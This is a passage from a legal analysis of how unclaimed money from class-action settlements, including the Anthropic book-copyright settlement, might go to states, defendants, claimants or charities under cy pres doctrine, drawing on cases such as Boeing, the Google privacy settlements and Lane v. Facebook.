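The state might not think the money worth pursuing. If owners failed to collect 1 percent of the $1.41 billion net fund, $14.1 million would go unclaimed nationwide. If a tenth of those owners had their last address in the state, it could ask for $1.4 million, which would earn about $42,000 a year at 3 percent. The state would be unlikely to object for that income alone, but it might well object to a precedent that let administrators ignore its law.

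### What owners would gain

Escheat is clearly better than redistribution for owners who eventually appear, because redistribution leaves them nothing. An heir could find a grandparent's name on a state list in 2040 and still collect. People search those lists for old bank accounts and wages, so an heir might find the money without having heard of the settlement. Escheat also means nobody has to choose a charity. In the homebuilder's case, the company's president sat on the volunteer board of the Nature Conservancy in Texas. In the carton case, lawyers from the litigation had proposed a foundation for research into their own field.

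How often owners collect is less certain. Texas told the court in *Paterson* that it returned about 30 percent of the value of the property it received each year. That is an old figure from a state defending its programme, and it covers all kinds of property, including some that owners knew they had lost. Owners of the unclaimed books would probably collect less, because most of them did not claim even though they were sent notices that did not come back as undeliverable.

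Escheat would be an expensive way to reach missing owners even if they eventually collected 30 percent of the money. If the settlement had sent the $91 million from unclaimed books to the states, missing owners would have collected about $27 million at that rate, and about $64 million would have stayed with the states. If they had collected only 5 percent, the owners of claimed books would have given up $20 for every dollar that reached a missing owner. Flaum's indirect benefit would not make up for that, because $64 million is about 19 cents per US resident, and foreign authors would get no share of it.

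Delay also costs the owners who come forward. Half of one book's equal share is about $1,468. If a state paid no interest, an author's heirs who collected that money after ten years would receive the same amount, while the state would have earned about $505 on it at 3 percent.

The case for escheat is much stronger for missing co-owners. JND knows the author's name and has calculated the payment, so a state could list the money under that name. If the money went in January 2028 to the state of the author's last known address, instead of to the publisher that filed, the publisher would gain nothing by failing to find the author, and the heirs could claim the money at any time. JND could still pay any publisher that produced a contract entitling it to the whole recovery.

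## Keeping leftover money from returning to the defendant

Rule 23 does not forbid reversion, the return of leftover money to the defendant, and American courts have sometimes ordered it. Most arguments for reversion are also arguments against giving the money to charity.

### The argument for a refund

In the dispute over arsenic in Bryan, Texas, Chief Judge Edith Jones argued that courts should ordinarily return leftover money to the defendant. She agreed with Higginbotham that the residents who were ill should get the money, but only because Arkema had waived its right to a refund. The two sides estimate how much it will take to satisfy the class members' claims, she reasoned, and a refund corrects their shared mistake if the estimate is too high. In her view, every other use of the money, including a second payment to claimants, charges the defendant for more than the harm it agreed to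 settle.

The argument is strongest against gifts to charity. Cy pres comes from trust law, where courts use it to save a gift that someone wanted to make, but a defendant settles only to avoid something worse. Jones quoted scholars who knew of no law enforced through class actions that required a wrongdoer to pay damages to an uninjured charity. In their view, a judge who gives leftover money to a charity turns compensation into a civil fine. Even Higginbotham thought Arkema seemed to have a better claim than any charity, unless the settlement provided otherwise.

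Jones relied on a 1989 decision about Southwest Airlines, in which more than $500,000 was left after every claimant had been paid in full. Southwest had given up its legal right to a refund, but the Fifth Circuit still found Southwest's claim compelling on fairness grounds because both sides had wrongly expected claims to use up at least $900,000. The deal the court approved split the money between Southwest and class counsel, so the lawyers also gained from what class members had not collected.

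Boeing got a refund in the same litigation that produced the Supreme Court's 1980 ruling on silent class members. The Second Circuit set out the facts in *Van Gemert v. the Boeing Company* (1984). In 1966 Boeing called in bonds that investors could exchange for shares. Investors who converted by 29 March received shares worth $316.25 for each $100 of bonds, while those who missed the deadline could get only $103.25. Holders of $1,544,300 of the bonds missed it, and the courts held that Boeing had not given them reasonable notice. They lost $213 per $100 of bonds, or $3,289,359 in total before interest.

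After a long search, the holders of 59.4 percent of those bonds had received their money. The trial judge returned the remaining $2,710,272 to Boeing on the condition that it announce the unclaimed money in its annual report for ten years and pay any valid claim, however late. The Second Circuit upheld the order. It refused to divide the money among the investors who had come forward, because the missing investors had the better right to it.

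This refund therefore treated missing owners better than redistribution would have, since Boeing kept their money available indefinitely, much as a state does under escheat. But Boeing was a poor choice of custodian because it kept whatever nobody claimed, and it had lost the case for giving these same investors poor notice. An annual report goes mainly to current shareholders, and the missing investors had failed to exchange their bonds for shares.

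The court also held that the federal statute on unclaimed court funds did not require the judge to send the money to the Treasury. The Seventh Circuit relied on the same statute that year when it sent the carton manufacturers' money to the Treasury.

In both cases, claimants had received everything the court or the settlement said they were owed. The Anthropic settlement, by contrast, only partly compensates owners. The parties also didn't make a shared mistake, since they knew roughly how many books the fund covered, expected some money to go uncollected and wrote a rule for it. With a refund, Anthropic would also have paid nothing for the legal releases it got from owners who didn't file claims.

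### Deterrence

New York and some of the investors argued that a refund would reward Boeing for its conduct and make class actions a weaker deterrent. The Second Circuit disagreed because this was a private dispute and Boeing had followed the letter of its contract on the advice of two outside law firms. It distinguished an earlier case in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued on the public's behalf and the court had refused a refund.

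Copyright law gives the deterrence argument more support. In 1952 the Supreme Court said that statutory damages are meant to discourage infringement as well as compensate the owner. Jones's complaint about civil fines is also weaker here, because Congress already allows awards larger than the owner's loss.

A settlement deters copying only if its cost doesn't fall when owners stay silent. Suppose a company copied 100,000 works and saved $40 million by not paying for them. It settles by promising $1,000 for each work that an owner claims, with a cap of $100 million. Lawyers call this a claims-made settlement, because the company pays only for claims that people make. The company's costs depend on how easy it is to claim:

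| Notice and claim form | Claims rate by work | Company pays | Gain or loss after the $40 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, reminders and a one-page form | 60 percent | $60 million | Loses $20 million |
| One email and a demand for the original contract | 15 percent | $15 million | Gains $25 million |

Under the second approach, where unclaimed money returns to the company, copying was profitable even though the announced settlement was $100 million. The company also has a reason to push for this approach, since every percentage point of works left unclaimed saves it $1 million. A $500,000 reminder campaign that brought in claims for another 10,000 works would give owners $10 million, and would cost the company $10.5 million if it paid for the campaign.

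The parties could offset a low claims rate by raising the payment per work, but only if they estimate the rate correctly. If they expect owners to claim 15 percent of the works, they can set the payment at $4,000 each, and the company will still pay $60 million if they are right. But the company helps to negotiate the notice and the form that determine the claims rate. Once the judge has approved the higher payment, every claim the company discourages saves it $4,000 instead of $1,000.

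A fixed fund of $60 million removes the company's incentive to keep claims low, because it pays the same amount whatever the claims rate. The fund doesn't give anyone a reason to look for missing owners. Owners who have claimed would still receive more if nobody else claimed, but they don't write the claim forms or negotiate the notice.

If the Anthropic settlement had returned the unclaimed books' shares to the company, Anthropic would have got back about $91 million at the final claims rate, or about $635 million at the mid-March rate. So it would have had reason to oppose the reminder emails, the extra time for submitting evidence and Class Counsel's decision not to require contracts from most claimants.

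### Refunds under other names

The federal court in San Francisco instructs parties in its written guidance to disclose any reversion of leftover money to the defendant and explain why it is appropriate, because the Ninth Circuit disfavours the practice. A settlement can have the same effect without mentioning a refund. In a claims-made settlement, for example, the company pays only the class members who file claims and keeps the money that would have gone to the others.

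In *Briseño v. Henderson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit examined a settlement with the food company ConAgra. Shoppers had sued it for labelling Wesson cooking oil "100% Natural" although the oil came from genetically modified crops. ConAgra agreed to pay 15 cents for each bottle that a shopper claimed. Fewer than 1 percent of the class filed claims, for a total of less than $1 million, while ConAgra agreed to pay class counsel nearly $7 million. The settlement also barred ConAgra from using the label again, a promise that the plaintiffs' expert valued at $27 million. Judge Kenneth Lee found the promise almost worthless because ConAgra had already sold the brand.

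The ConAgra deal also had a second kind of hidden refund, in a clause about legal fees. If the judge awarded class counsel less than the agreed maximum, ConAgra would keep the difference. For example, if a company sets aside $7 million for fees under such a clause and the judge awards $4 million, the company keeps the remaining $3 million and the class gets none of it, so class members have little reason to challenge the fee. ConAgra had also agreed not to oppose the lawyers' request. Lee saw a risk that a defendant would accept generous fees in exchange for paying the class less.

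The court cancelled the approval and sent the case back. It held that judges must examine fee arrangements for these warning signs even when the parties settle after class certification, but it did not ban claims-made payments or fee-return clauses. The Seventh Circuit went further in *Pearson v. NBTY* (2014) by comparing the lawyers' fee with what class members actually receive.

The Anthropic settlement avoids the fee problem by paying the lawyers out of the owners' fund. Every $1 million in fees that the judge refuses to award adds about $2.22 to the payment for each claimed book.

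A company can also recover part of a settlement's cost by counting donations it would have made anyway. Suppose it gives $4 million a year to literacy charities and promises another $5 million as part of a settlement. If its total giving that year rises only to $6 million, the promise has cost it $2 million. The Ninth Circuit raised this problem in 2012, when it rejected a settlement over Kellogg's claims that Frosted Mini-Wheats improved children's attention. Kellogg had promised $5.5 million worth of food to charities that feed the poor, but the agreement left unclear how the food would be valued and whether Kellogg could use donations it had already budgeted. An agreement can prevent this by requiring the company to pay in cash and to give the full amount on top of a baseline, such as its average giving over the previous three years.

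Paying later can also make a settlement cheaper for the defendant. At a rate of 4 percent, paying the last two instalments twelve and twenty-four months after preliminary approval would have saved Anthropic about $51 million if they had carried no interest. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* charges interest at the three-month US Treasury bill rate, which recovers most of that. The rate rises by nine percentage points if Anthropic misses a payment and doesn't make it within the 30-day grace period.

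### The British rail fares settlement

Justin Gutmann, a consumer campaigner, sued several British rail companies on behalf of passengers. He argued that the companies had done too little to sell or publicise "boundary fares", which spare passengers from paying again for the part of a journey that another ticket covers. Stagecoach, which ran trains in south-west England until 2017, settled in 2024 for up to £25 million in damages. It also agreed to pay £4.75 million towards Gutmann's costs and £750,000 for notifying passengers and paying their claims.

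According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Justin Gutmann v First MTR South Western Trains Limited and Another* (2025), passengers submitted 15,274 claims by the deadline, and the administrator accepted 7,290. With four more that turned up later, the valid claims came to £216,725, or 0.9 percent of the £25 million. Valid claimants made up about 0.5 percent of the class of roughly 1.4 million people. Gutmann's side had hoped for a claims rate of 10 to 20 percent.

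The settlement divided the £25 million according to how much evidence a passenger had. The largest part, £19 million, was for people who could show how much they had overpaid, and it attracted only 159 claims. About 96 percent of the claims were for the part that required the least proof and paid at most £30 a person. Gutmann blamed the public's fear of online fraud and the difficulty of remembering train journeys from at least eight years earlier. Photographers and bloggers would face a similar problem if they had to prove which of their works an AI company had copied.

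Stagecoach had to pay no more than £10.2 million of the damages unless valid claims exceeded that figure. Its commitments of £30.5 million ended up as follows:

| Destination | Amount |
|---|---|
| Passengers | £0.22 million |
| Access to Justice Foundation, a charity that supports free legal help | £3.78 million |
| Lawyers, the litigation funder and insurers, from unclaimed damages | £6.2 million |
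| Fixed payments for legal and distribution costs | £5.5 million |
| Kept by Stagecoach | £14.8 million |

The £750,000 for distribution was more than three times what passengers received. The litigation funder, Woodsford, had paid for the case in return for a share of the proceeds, and the insurers had covered the risk of losing.

The £10.2 million limit also changed who benefited from low turnout. Gutmann's side could ask for any part of that sum that passengers did not claim, and its unpaid costs exceeded the whole amount. Stagecoach therefore expected to pay £10.2 million whether passengers claimed all of it or nothing. Up to that limit, each pound paid to a passenger reduced what Gutmann's lawyers, funder and insurers could receive.

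The lawyers don't seem to have acted on that incentive. They redesigned the claims website, stopped requiring proof of address and advertised on the London Underground. The tribunal found that nobody had behaved improperly, but it would be safer not to rely on the lawyers' good conduct.

The case also shows why a defendant might insist on a limit. In October 2025 another panel of the tribunal ruled for the rail companies that had not settled. Stagecoach paid £15.7 million to leave a case that the other companies won, and it would probably have refused to pay a fixed £25 million. Redistribution would not have solved the problem either, because dividing £10.2 million among 7,290 people would have given each about £1,400, when most had claimed no more than £30.

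According to Monckton Chambers' *First CAT Post-Distribution Decision*, when the tribunal approved the settlement, it ruled that it could not order a payment to charity. It later made clear that it expected one, and Gutmann's side agreed to give the foundation £4 million minus whatever passengers received. Woodsford and the insurers wanted £2 million of this to come from the money Stagecoach was keeping. The tribunal refused because that would have rewritten an agreement it had already approved. When it approved the settlement, it had doubted that claims would ever exceed £10.2 million.

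The Competition Appeal Tribunal concluded that it should examine the likely claims rate before approving a settlement and, where possible, when it first allows a class action to proceed. It also wanted future settlements and funding agreements to state that unclaimed money can go to charity. The two sides in the rail case settled shortly before the trial, which left no time to study the likely claims rate. Refusing approval would have forced Gutmann to give up Stagecoach's money and go to trial with an uncertain chance of winning.

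In Britain, the tribunal may still approve a settlement that returns unclaimed money to the defendant, but a defendant who loses at trial can't get unclaimed damages back (Legal 500, *Distribution in Collective Proceedings*). This difference encourages companies to settle, and gives them a reason to prefer settlements that few people will claim from. In August 2025 the government asked for views on what should happen to unclaimed settlement money (Brown 2025, *The CAT's Thinking On Settlement Fund Distribution*).

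### What influence Anthropic keeps

Anthropic can't benefit the way Stagecoach did. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* bars refunds to the company and its insurers unless the settlement terminates under section 7.1 or 7.2. Clauses like these usually apply when a court refuses approval or an appeal overturns it. The agreement schedules payments to owners after the appeal period ends, so a refund was very unlikely by the time owners began receiving money in November 2026.

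The plaintiffs choose any charity that receives leftover money, but they need Anthropic's consent, which it may not unreasonably withhold. Anthropic therefore has less influence than Arkema had in Texas, where the judge asked both sides for proposals, class counsel did not reply, and three of the four recipients came from Arkema's list.

The agreement doesn't define an unreasonable refusal. The plaintiffs might, for example, propose a writers' organisation that helps authors sue AI companies. Its work might closely match the class's interests, but Anthropic could plausibly argue that refusing to fund its opponents was reasonable. Class counsel would then have to pick another charity or ask the judge to overrule the company. The fund pays for disposing of leftover money, so a long dispute could use up much of a small sum. To avoid this, the lawyers might propose only charities that Anthropic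 was sure to accept, which would give the company influence over the choice even if it never refused one.

Requiring Anthropic's consent to the choice of recipient could also let leftover money return to the company indirectly. If the money went to a charity that Anthropic already supported, the company could cut its own next donation by the same amount.

Very little is at stake in this settlement, because repeated redistribution should leave only a few thousand dollars. The same clause would matter far more in a settlement over billions of images, where payments might be too small to send and hundreds of millions of dollars could go to charity. A better clause could read:

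> Class Counsel will propose a recipient, and the Court will choose one after class members have had notice and a chance to object. The Defendant may not propose, approve or veto a recipient. The recipient may not use the money for litigation against any party to this agreement. The Defendant may not count the money towards any donation it has made, promised or budgeted.

The limit on litigation addresses a defendant's most reasonable concern without giving it a veto. The last sentence is harder to enforce, because a company can reduce its donations the next year without explaining why. A judge could ask the company to report its donations to the chosen charity for the three years before the payment and the two years after.

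## Deciding whether a charity may receive the money

The Anthropic settlement allows a gift to charity only if another round of payments to copyright owners would cost more than it delivered. Several federal appeals courts give class members much the same priority over charities in other settlements. But the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, where most of the large American AI companies are based, also approves some settlements that pay charities without offering class members any money.

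### From wills to class actions

Cy pres began as a way to save charitable gifts. If a donor left money for a purpose that later became impossible, a court could redirect it to the closest purpose the donor would probably have accepted. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money in his will for the campaign against slavery, but slavery had ended by the time the highest court in Massachusetts ruled on the will in 1867. The court redirected the money to educating freed slaves.

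In 1972 a student article in the *University of Chicago Law Review* proposed using the same idea for unclaimed damages. Judges were wary at first. In 1973 the Second Circuit rejected a plan to compensate about six million small share traders by passing their damages to future traders, who might not be the same people. The plan would also have let the plaintiffs avoid proving each trader's losses.

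The Ninth Circuit's *Six (6) Mexican Workers v. Arizona Citrus Growers* (1990) removed part of that objection. The judges held that cy pres can't replace proof of what a defendant owes, but that once a valid judgment has fixed the sum, only the class has an interest in where the unclaimed part goes.

Judge Ferdinand Fernandez agreed with the result in that case but thought the comparison with wills failed when nobody entitled to the money had expressed a wish about it. He accepted cy pres if the parties had written it into a settlement. The Anthropic agreement includes such a provision, but the class representatives and their lawyers consented to it, not the heirs whose shares might go to a charity.

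### Gifts of leftovers and gifts of the whole fund

Judges use "cy pres" both for gifts of leftover settlement money and for settlements that pay outside organisations instead of class members. In March 2026 a federal judge in California approved a gift of $122,101.51 to a consumer group (Mealey's, *122K Cy Pres Award Approved In $27.5M Thomson Reuters Data-Selling Settlement*, 2026). This was the last 0.4 percent of a settlement over the sale of Californians' personal information. Five months later the Ninth Circuit upheld a privacy settlement with Google in which class members could claim nothing and 21 organisations shared $42.64 million.

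Bartholomew (2015), in *Saving Charitable Settlements*, argued that courts should stop treating gifts of leftover money and charity-only settlements as the same thing, and proposed calling the leftovers "cy pres remainders". The distinction matters to missing owners because leftovers go to charity only after someone has tried to pay the owners. In a charity-only settlement nobody tries, so even owners who are easy to find get no money.

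### Section 3.07

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors that publishes statements of what the law is or ought to be. Its *Principles of the Law of Aggregate Litigation* (2010) include a rule on cy pres, section 3.07. The rule binds nobody until a court adopts it, but it has become the usual starting point. It sets out these steps for a judge reviewing a settlement:

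1. Pay class members directly if the administrator can identify them with reasonable effort and the payments are large enough to be worth sending.
2. If money remains, pay the members who took part again, unless the sums are too small to send or there is a specific reason why another payment would be impossible or unfair.
3. If neither kind of payment is viable, approve a recipient "whose interests reasonably approximate those being pursued by the class". The judge may accept a recipient without that connection only if a thorough search finds none that has it.

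The exception for unfair payments covers people who have already recovered all their losses, much like the windfall exception in *Klier*. In the Anthropic case, the first two steps should use up nearly all the money. If 6 percent goes uncollected each time, as assumed earlier, only about $9,700 would reach a charity.

Courts disagree about how close the match must be. After a $590 million settlement, a class member argued that the charity had to be the "next-best" recipient after the class. The judge instead applied section 3.07, according to the American Law Institute's *Court Adopts Aggregate Litigation Principles Cy Pres Distribution*. A "next-best" rule implies that only one charity qualifies, but several can reasonably approximate the interests of a class. Section 3.07 is looser and easier to apply, but it gives whoever proposes the charity more room to pick a favourite.

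Courts also differ on what to do when no charity fits. Section 3.07 allows a gift to an unrelated charity as a last resort, while the Ninth Circuit tells judges to consider sending the money to the US Treasury. The Ninth Circuit's fallback is better for missing owners because they can still claim the money from the Treasury.

### How courts test the match

The workers in the Arizona case were 1,349 undocumented Mexicans who had picked citrus fruit in the 1976–77 season. The growers had broken a federal law on the workers' housing, transport, written terms and employment records. The trial judge awarded $1,846,500 and ordered that any unclaimed money above $50,000 go to the Inter-American Foundation, which ran aid projects in parts of Mexico where many of the workers probably lived.

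The Ninth Circuit cut the award to about $850,000. It also cancelled the gift because the foundation could have spent the money on any project it liked, the trial judge had not arranged any supervision, and there was no reasonable certainty that any worker would benefit. The court refused to return the money to the growers, since the law was meant to deter violations. Many workers could not be found largely because the growers had not kept the addresses the law required. After 13 years of litigation, no worker had received any money.

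In *Nachshin v. AOL* (2011), the Ninth Circuit turned those reasons into a test. AOL had earned about $2 million, or 3 cents for each of its 66 million subscribers, from advertisements it added to the bottom of their emails. Sending payments would have cost far more than the payments were worth, so the two sides agreed that AOL would instead give $110,000 to charities, including a legal aid foundation in Los Angeles, Boys and Girls Clubs in Los Angeles and Santa Monica, and a foundation that supports the federal courts' research arm.

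The court rejected the gifts because none of them met its requirements for a charity:

- its work must address the objectives of the laws behind the lawsuit;
- it must target the class, including the places where members live;
- there must be reasonable certainty that members will benefit.

The parties had claimed that no charity could suit such a varied class. The judges answered that all the members used the internet, and that many organisations protect internet users from fraud.

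The First Circuit's *In re Lupron Marketing and Sales Practices Litigation* (2012) allowed a looser match. Patients had sued the maker of Lupron, a drug for prostate cancer and several other conditions, for inflating its price. The settlement set aside $40 million for patients. Only about 11,000 patients or their families filed claims, out of a class of tens or hundreds of thousands. The judges attributed the low number to how many patients had died. About $11.4 million was left.

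In the Lupron settlement, the claimants wanted the leftover money. They had already received half of what they had spent on the drug, which was 167 percent of their estimated losses, so the First Circuit considered another payment a windfall. The trial judge had also rejected a new search for missing patients because it would cost at least $1.74 million and probably find few people. He gave the money to a Harvard cancer centre and the Prostate Cancer Foundation, and the appeals court upheld his decision.

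The gift to cancer research suited the patients, who had bought the drug because they were ill, although it did nothing about the drug prices they had sued over. The First Circuit's considerations included the nature of the injury, the interests and location of the class, and the reason the money had gone unclaimed. The last is especially relevant to copyright owners, because a charity can work on the problem that left the money unclaimed.

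### Settlements that pay only charities

*Confounding Interests* (2024), a law review note, gives the usual grounds for paying only charities: the class is too large for anyone to identify its members, or the fund is too small to give each member a meaningful sum. Google has relied on both grounds.

Google's Street View cars, which photograph roads for online maps, had also collected emails and passwords from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks. Google paid $13 million to settle the resulting lawsuit, which covered about 60 million people, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Approval of Injunctive Relief and Cy Pres Settlement*. After fees, the money went to nine internet privacy groups. An equal share of the $13 million would have been about 22 cents, and hardly anyone could know whether a car had passed while their network was sending data. The Ninth Circuit upheld the settlement,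 according to Justia's *Joffe v. Google, Inc* (2021).

The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, was stricter in a case where the plaintiffs alleged that Google had placed tracking cookies on browsers whose settings should have blocked them. Google agreed to pay $5.5 million to cover the lawyers, the named plaintiffs and gifts to six data privacy organisations, according to Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *Third Circuit Vacates Cy Pres Settlement* (2019).

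The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) noted that the Third Circuit did not object in principle to paying only charities. The court cancelled approval of the Google settlement partly because the parties had used a type of class action designed for court orders, not damages, yet the release covered class members' claims for money. The judges were also "troubled" by existing ties between the charities and Google or class counsel, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *In re Google Inc. Cookie Placement Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

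The parties tried again with a class seeking damages, but in July 2023 a new judge refused to approve it because they had no reliable way to tell who belonged to the class. Mayer Brown (2026), Google's law firm, announced that on 27 August 2026 Judge Joshua Wolson refused to certify any class. His ruling described years of searching through Google's records without finding a way to identify the members (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 2026). More than 14 years after the first lawsuits, neither the browser users nor the privacy groups have received any money. The users keep their claims, but few people would sue individually over a cookie.

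One day before that ruling, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, by two votes to one, in *Patacsil v. Google LLC* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Google had stored the locations of phone users who had switched off a setting called Location History. Google agreed to change its conduct and pay $62 million. The class contained about 247.7 million people, roughly three-quarters of the US population, so an equal share was at most 25 cents.

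The objectors pointed out that few people file claims, and that if 1.5 percent of the class did, each could receive nearly $17 before fees and costs. The majority replied that the other 98.5 percent would then get nothing, and that processing the claims would use up money that could pay for privacy work. It also accepted evidence that Google could not tell from its records who belonged to the class.

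Judge Danielle Forrest dissented. The trial judge had relied on estimates of what it would cost to process claims, and she thought those estimates supported paying people. Applying them to the $42.64 million that went to the charities gives these payments:

| Share of the class that claims | Claimants | Cost of processing | Payment to each claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.5 million | $1.9 million | $16.45 |
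| 3 percent | 7.4 million | $4.0 million | $5.20 |
| 7 percent | 17.3 million | $8.2 million | $1.99 |

Forrest has the better argument on cost, because four-fifths of the money would reach claimants even in the most expensive case. The majority's concern about identifying valid claimants is stronger, because anyone could have claimed to have switched off a setting years earlier. But administrators of consumer settlements routinely accept sworn statements and check for fraud, and nobody had tried either here.

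The Ninth Circuit has never said how small each class member's share must be before a settlement can give the money to charity instead. The shares in these cases were around 25 cents or less, but the share in *Lane v. Facebook* was about $1.81. The earlier LAION-5B example came to 24 cents per training image, almost the same as the share in the location case, so an AI company could argue that all of such a fund should go to charity.

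The argument is mistaken because one person may be owed money for many pictures. A photographer with 200 pictures would be due $48, while someone who had posted five holiday photos would be due $1.20. The administrator could pay everyone owed at least $5, meaning anyone with 21 or more pictures, and consider a charity only for the rest of the money. That would apply section 3.07 to each member separately, so professional photographers would still be paid even though most people are due tiny sums.

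### Objections to paying charities

Critics object most strongly that class members give up their claims and get nothing back. Forrest observed that nobody would call an individual plaintiff compensated if a court had given all of that plaintiff's damages to charity. The Ninth Circuit majority replied that privacy work benefits the class indirectly, and that members also gained from Google's promise to change its conduct. The failed cookie settlement supports a more practical reply, that the alternative to paying charities is sometimes no payment at all.

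The objection is weak when the gift comes from money left over after everyone has had a chance to claim. An owner who missed the Anthropic deadline wouldn't get anything if the leftover money went to existing claimants either, whereas a charity could conceivably do something for them.

Another objection is that judges become grant-makers. In the Lupron case, the settlement let the trial judge distribute the leftover money as he saw fit. He first favoured a group of four doctors. The cancer centre learned about the money from his published order and applied too. He invited the public to comment on the rival proposals before choosing. The First Circuit upheld the result but expressed "unease" with federal judges in that role.

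*Cy Pres Relief and the Pathologies of the Modern Class Action* (2010), by law professor Martin Redish and two co-authors, makes the constitutional version of this argument. It argues that federal courts may decide only real disputes between opposing parties, and that a charity the defendant never harmed has no dispute with anyone. The objectors in the location case raised a similar point on appeal about the judge's choice and supervision of recipients. All three appeals judges refused to rule on it because the objectors had not raised it in the trial court, though Forrest wrote that the issue deserved an answer.

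Defenders reply that the parties normally choose the recipient and the judge only reviews the choice, as with any other settlement term. *Leading Cases on Objections to Cy Pres Awards in Class Action Settlements*, a guide for lawyers defending such gifts, counts ten federal appeals courts that have approved them over objections. Still, once the parties agree on a charity, nobody has a reason to argue against it. Rhonda Wasserman's *Cy Pres in Class Action Settlements* (2014) therefore proposed that judges appoint a devil's advocate to oppose the gift. The expense would be easy to justify for a gift of $42 million, but not for one of $9,700.

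Class members may also dislike the charity's work. The objectors to the location settlement complained that nine of the 21 recipients, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, did ideological work that many class members opposed. The majority answered that no charity could please 247.7 million people. That is true, but a judge could prefer a recipient that fewer class members would oppose, if it would do as much good.

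Copyright owners of books disagree about AI. Among the objectors to the Anthropic settlement, one wanted the company to delete its models and others wanted new licensing schemes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A charity that campaigned for either result would be spending some owners' money against their views. Both groups would benefit from help with tracing copyright owners or understanding a contract.

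The last objection is that a gift may repair no injury. The Institute for Legal Reform (2020), which campaigns for business, complains that uninjured third parties collect money intended for class members. Redish and his co-authors, like Chief Judge Jones in the Texas arsenic case, objected that such gifts amount to a civil fine. In the Arizona case, Fernandez similarly worried that judges would punish defendants in the name of social policy without helping anyone the defendants had wronged.

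The usual reply is that these payments deter wrongdoing. Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor, argued in *Do Class Action Lawyers Make Too Little?* (2010) that when each person's loss is tiny, the point of a class action is to make the defendant pay, because compensation of a few cents matters to nobody. Copyright damages are also partly meant to deter, so the argument applies to AI companies too. But it only explains why the money shouldn't go back to the defendant. Anthropic would pay the same amount whether the money went to the Treasury, the copyright owners who filed claims or an unrelated charity, so a charity still has to show that it would help the class.

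Jay Tidmarsh argues in *Cy Pres and the Optimal Class Action* (2014) that lawyers would have less reason to accept a settlement that paid only charities if part of their fee depended on how much money reached class members.

### Which charities fit a settlement over books

Applying the Ninth Circuit's requirements to some likely uses of leftover Anthropic money gives the following results:

| Use of the money | Connection to the claim | Who would benefit | Fit |
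|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing heirs and recording who owns their books | Owners can't license or defend a copyright they don't know they have | Missing owners | Close |
| Free legal advice on copyright and AI contracts | Copying without permission | Mostly living authors | Close |
| Hardship grants for writers | None with the copying itself | Some authors in the class | Moderate |
| Literacy and library programmes | Copyright's general aim of encouraging learning | Mostly readers | Weak |
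| General AI research | None | Researchers and AI companies | Poor |

Helping missing authors' estates fits best because it addresses why the money went unclaimed. A project could trace heirs, help them get letters proving that rights had returned to the author, and publish a current contact for each estate. The Harry Ransom Center in Texas and the University of Reading in England already run WATCH, a free database of contacts for writers' and artists' copyrights. Their locations suit a class with many British owners, and an established database would meet the Ninth Circuit's concern about recipients with no record of service.

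If a charity can find the heirs, the administrator could have found them too and paid them directly. Judge Alsup, who handled the Anthropic case before Judge Martínez-Olguín, took that view in May 2025 in a case about Vietnam veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange. According to Maatman, Anderson and Perry (2025), in *California Federal Court Rejects Cy Pres Distribution In Massive Class Action*, he refused to let class counsel give away more than $63 million owed to veterans who had died. Neither the 1991 agreement in that case nor any statute allowed a gift. He told the lawyers to search again for survivors, using investigators and advertisements. The article, published by the firm Duane Morris, adds that he wanted more effort to pay estates that had already closed, even if that was costly.

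His reasoning supports a search before the money goes to anyone else, but the Anthropic settlement didn't set aside money for a search. A gift could still help an estate after its share had gone elsewhere. The release covers only Anthropic's past use of the listed books, so the heirs could still license the book, sue over later copying or claim from another company's settlement if someone told them they owned it.

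General AI research shares only its subject with the lawsuit. In the location case, research into privacy qualified because the class had sued over privacy. The equivalent for authors would be research that helps them protect their work, for example by detecting whether a company trained a model on a particular book. A grant for making models more accurate or efficient would mostly help the companies that build them, including Anthropic.

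Literacy and library charities are a harder case. The 2009 version of the Google Books settlement would have given them the unclaimed money, and the US Constitution gives Congress power over copyright to promote learning. More readers also lead to more book sales in the long run. However, the same reasoning would justify paying almost any educational charity, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the Boys and Girls Clubs in the AOL case because their work had no connection to the claims. A literacy programme would have a closer connection if it had to spend the grant on books from the Works List, since their authors and publishers would earn royalties. But many missing owners' books are out of print, so most of that money would go to owners who had already been paid.

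A library can be an opponent of the class. HarperCollins and three other publishers sued the Internet Archive, one of the 21 recipients in the location case, for lending scanned copies of their printed books online. The publishers won, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another recipient, helped defend the archive. Both may be reasonable choices for people whose phones were tracked, but many owners of book copyrights would see a gift to either as paying their opponents.

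## Choosing the charity without favouritism

Lawyers may choose a charity for the wrong reason even when its work suits the class. The defendant may already give it money, or one of the lawyers may have studied there. Missing owners won't be in court to ask about such ties. The two best-known complaints about them concern privacy settlements with Facebook and Google.

### The foundation with a Facebook director

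In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, a program that told users' friends what the users had bought or rented on other companies' websites. Sean Lane, the lead plaintiff, complained that Facebook had told more than 700 people about a ring he had bought as a surprise for his wife. Judge Procter Hug's opinion in *Lane v. Facebook* (2012) describes the settlement, in which Facebook agreed to shut Beacon down and pay $9.5 million. About $3 million of that covered lawyers' fees, costs and payments to the named plaintiffs. The other $6.5 million went to a new charity, the Digital Trust Foundation, and the 3.7 million class members got no money.

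The foundation would make grants for education about online privacy. One of its three directors was Timothy Sparapani, Facebook's director of public policy. A grant needed two votes, so Sparapani could not direct money alone, but the plan for replacing directors needed the approval of all three. Lawyers for both sides would sit on an advisory board. The charter barred the foundation from lobbying or bringing lawsuits.

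Neither side's lawyers had been comfortable naming existing charities, so their mediator suggested a new foundation that would choose later. Hug, writing for two of the three appeals judges, saw no problem with Facebook's seat on the foundation and held that the notice to class members did not have to mention it. He reasoned that Facebook had bargained for the seat so that nobody could use the money to harm the company, and that the foundation could protect Facebook's interests and still help users. The weakness in this reasoning is that the money was no longer Facebook's, because the class had given up its claims in exchange for it.

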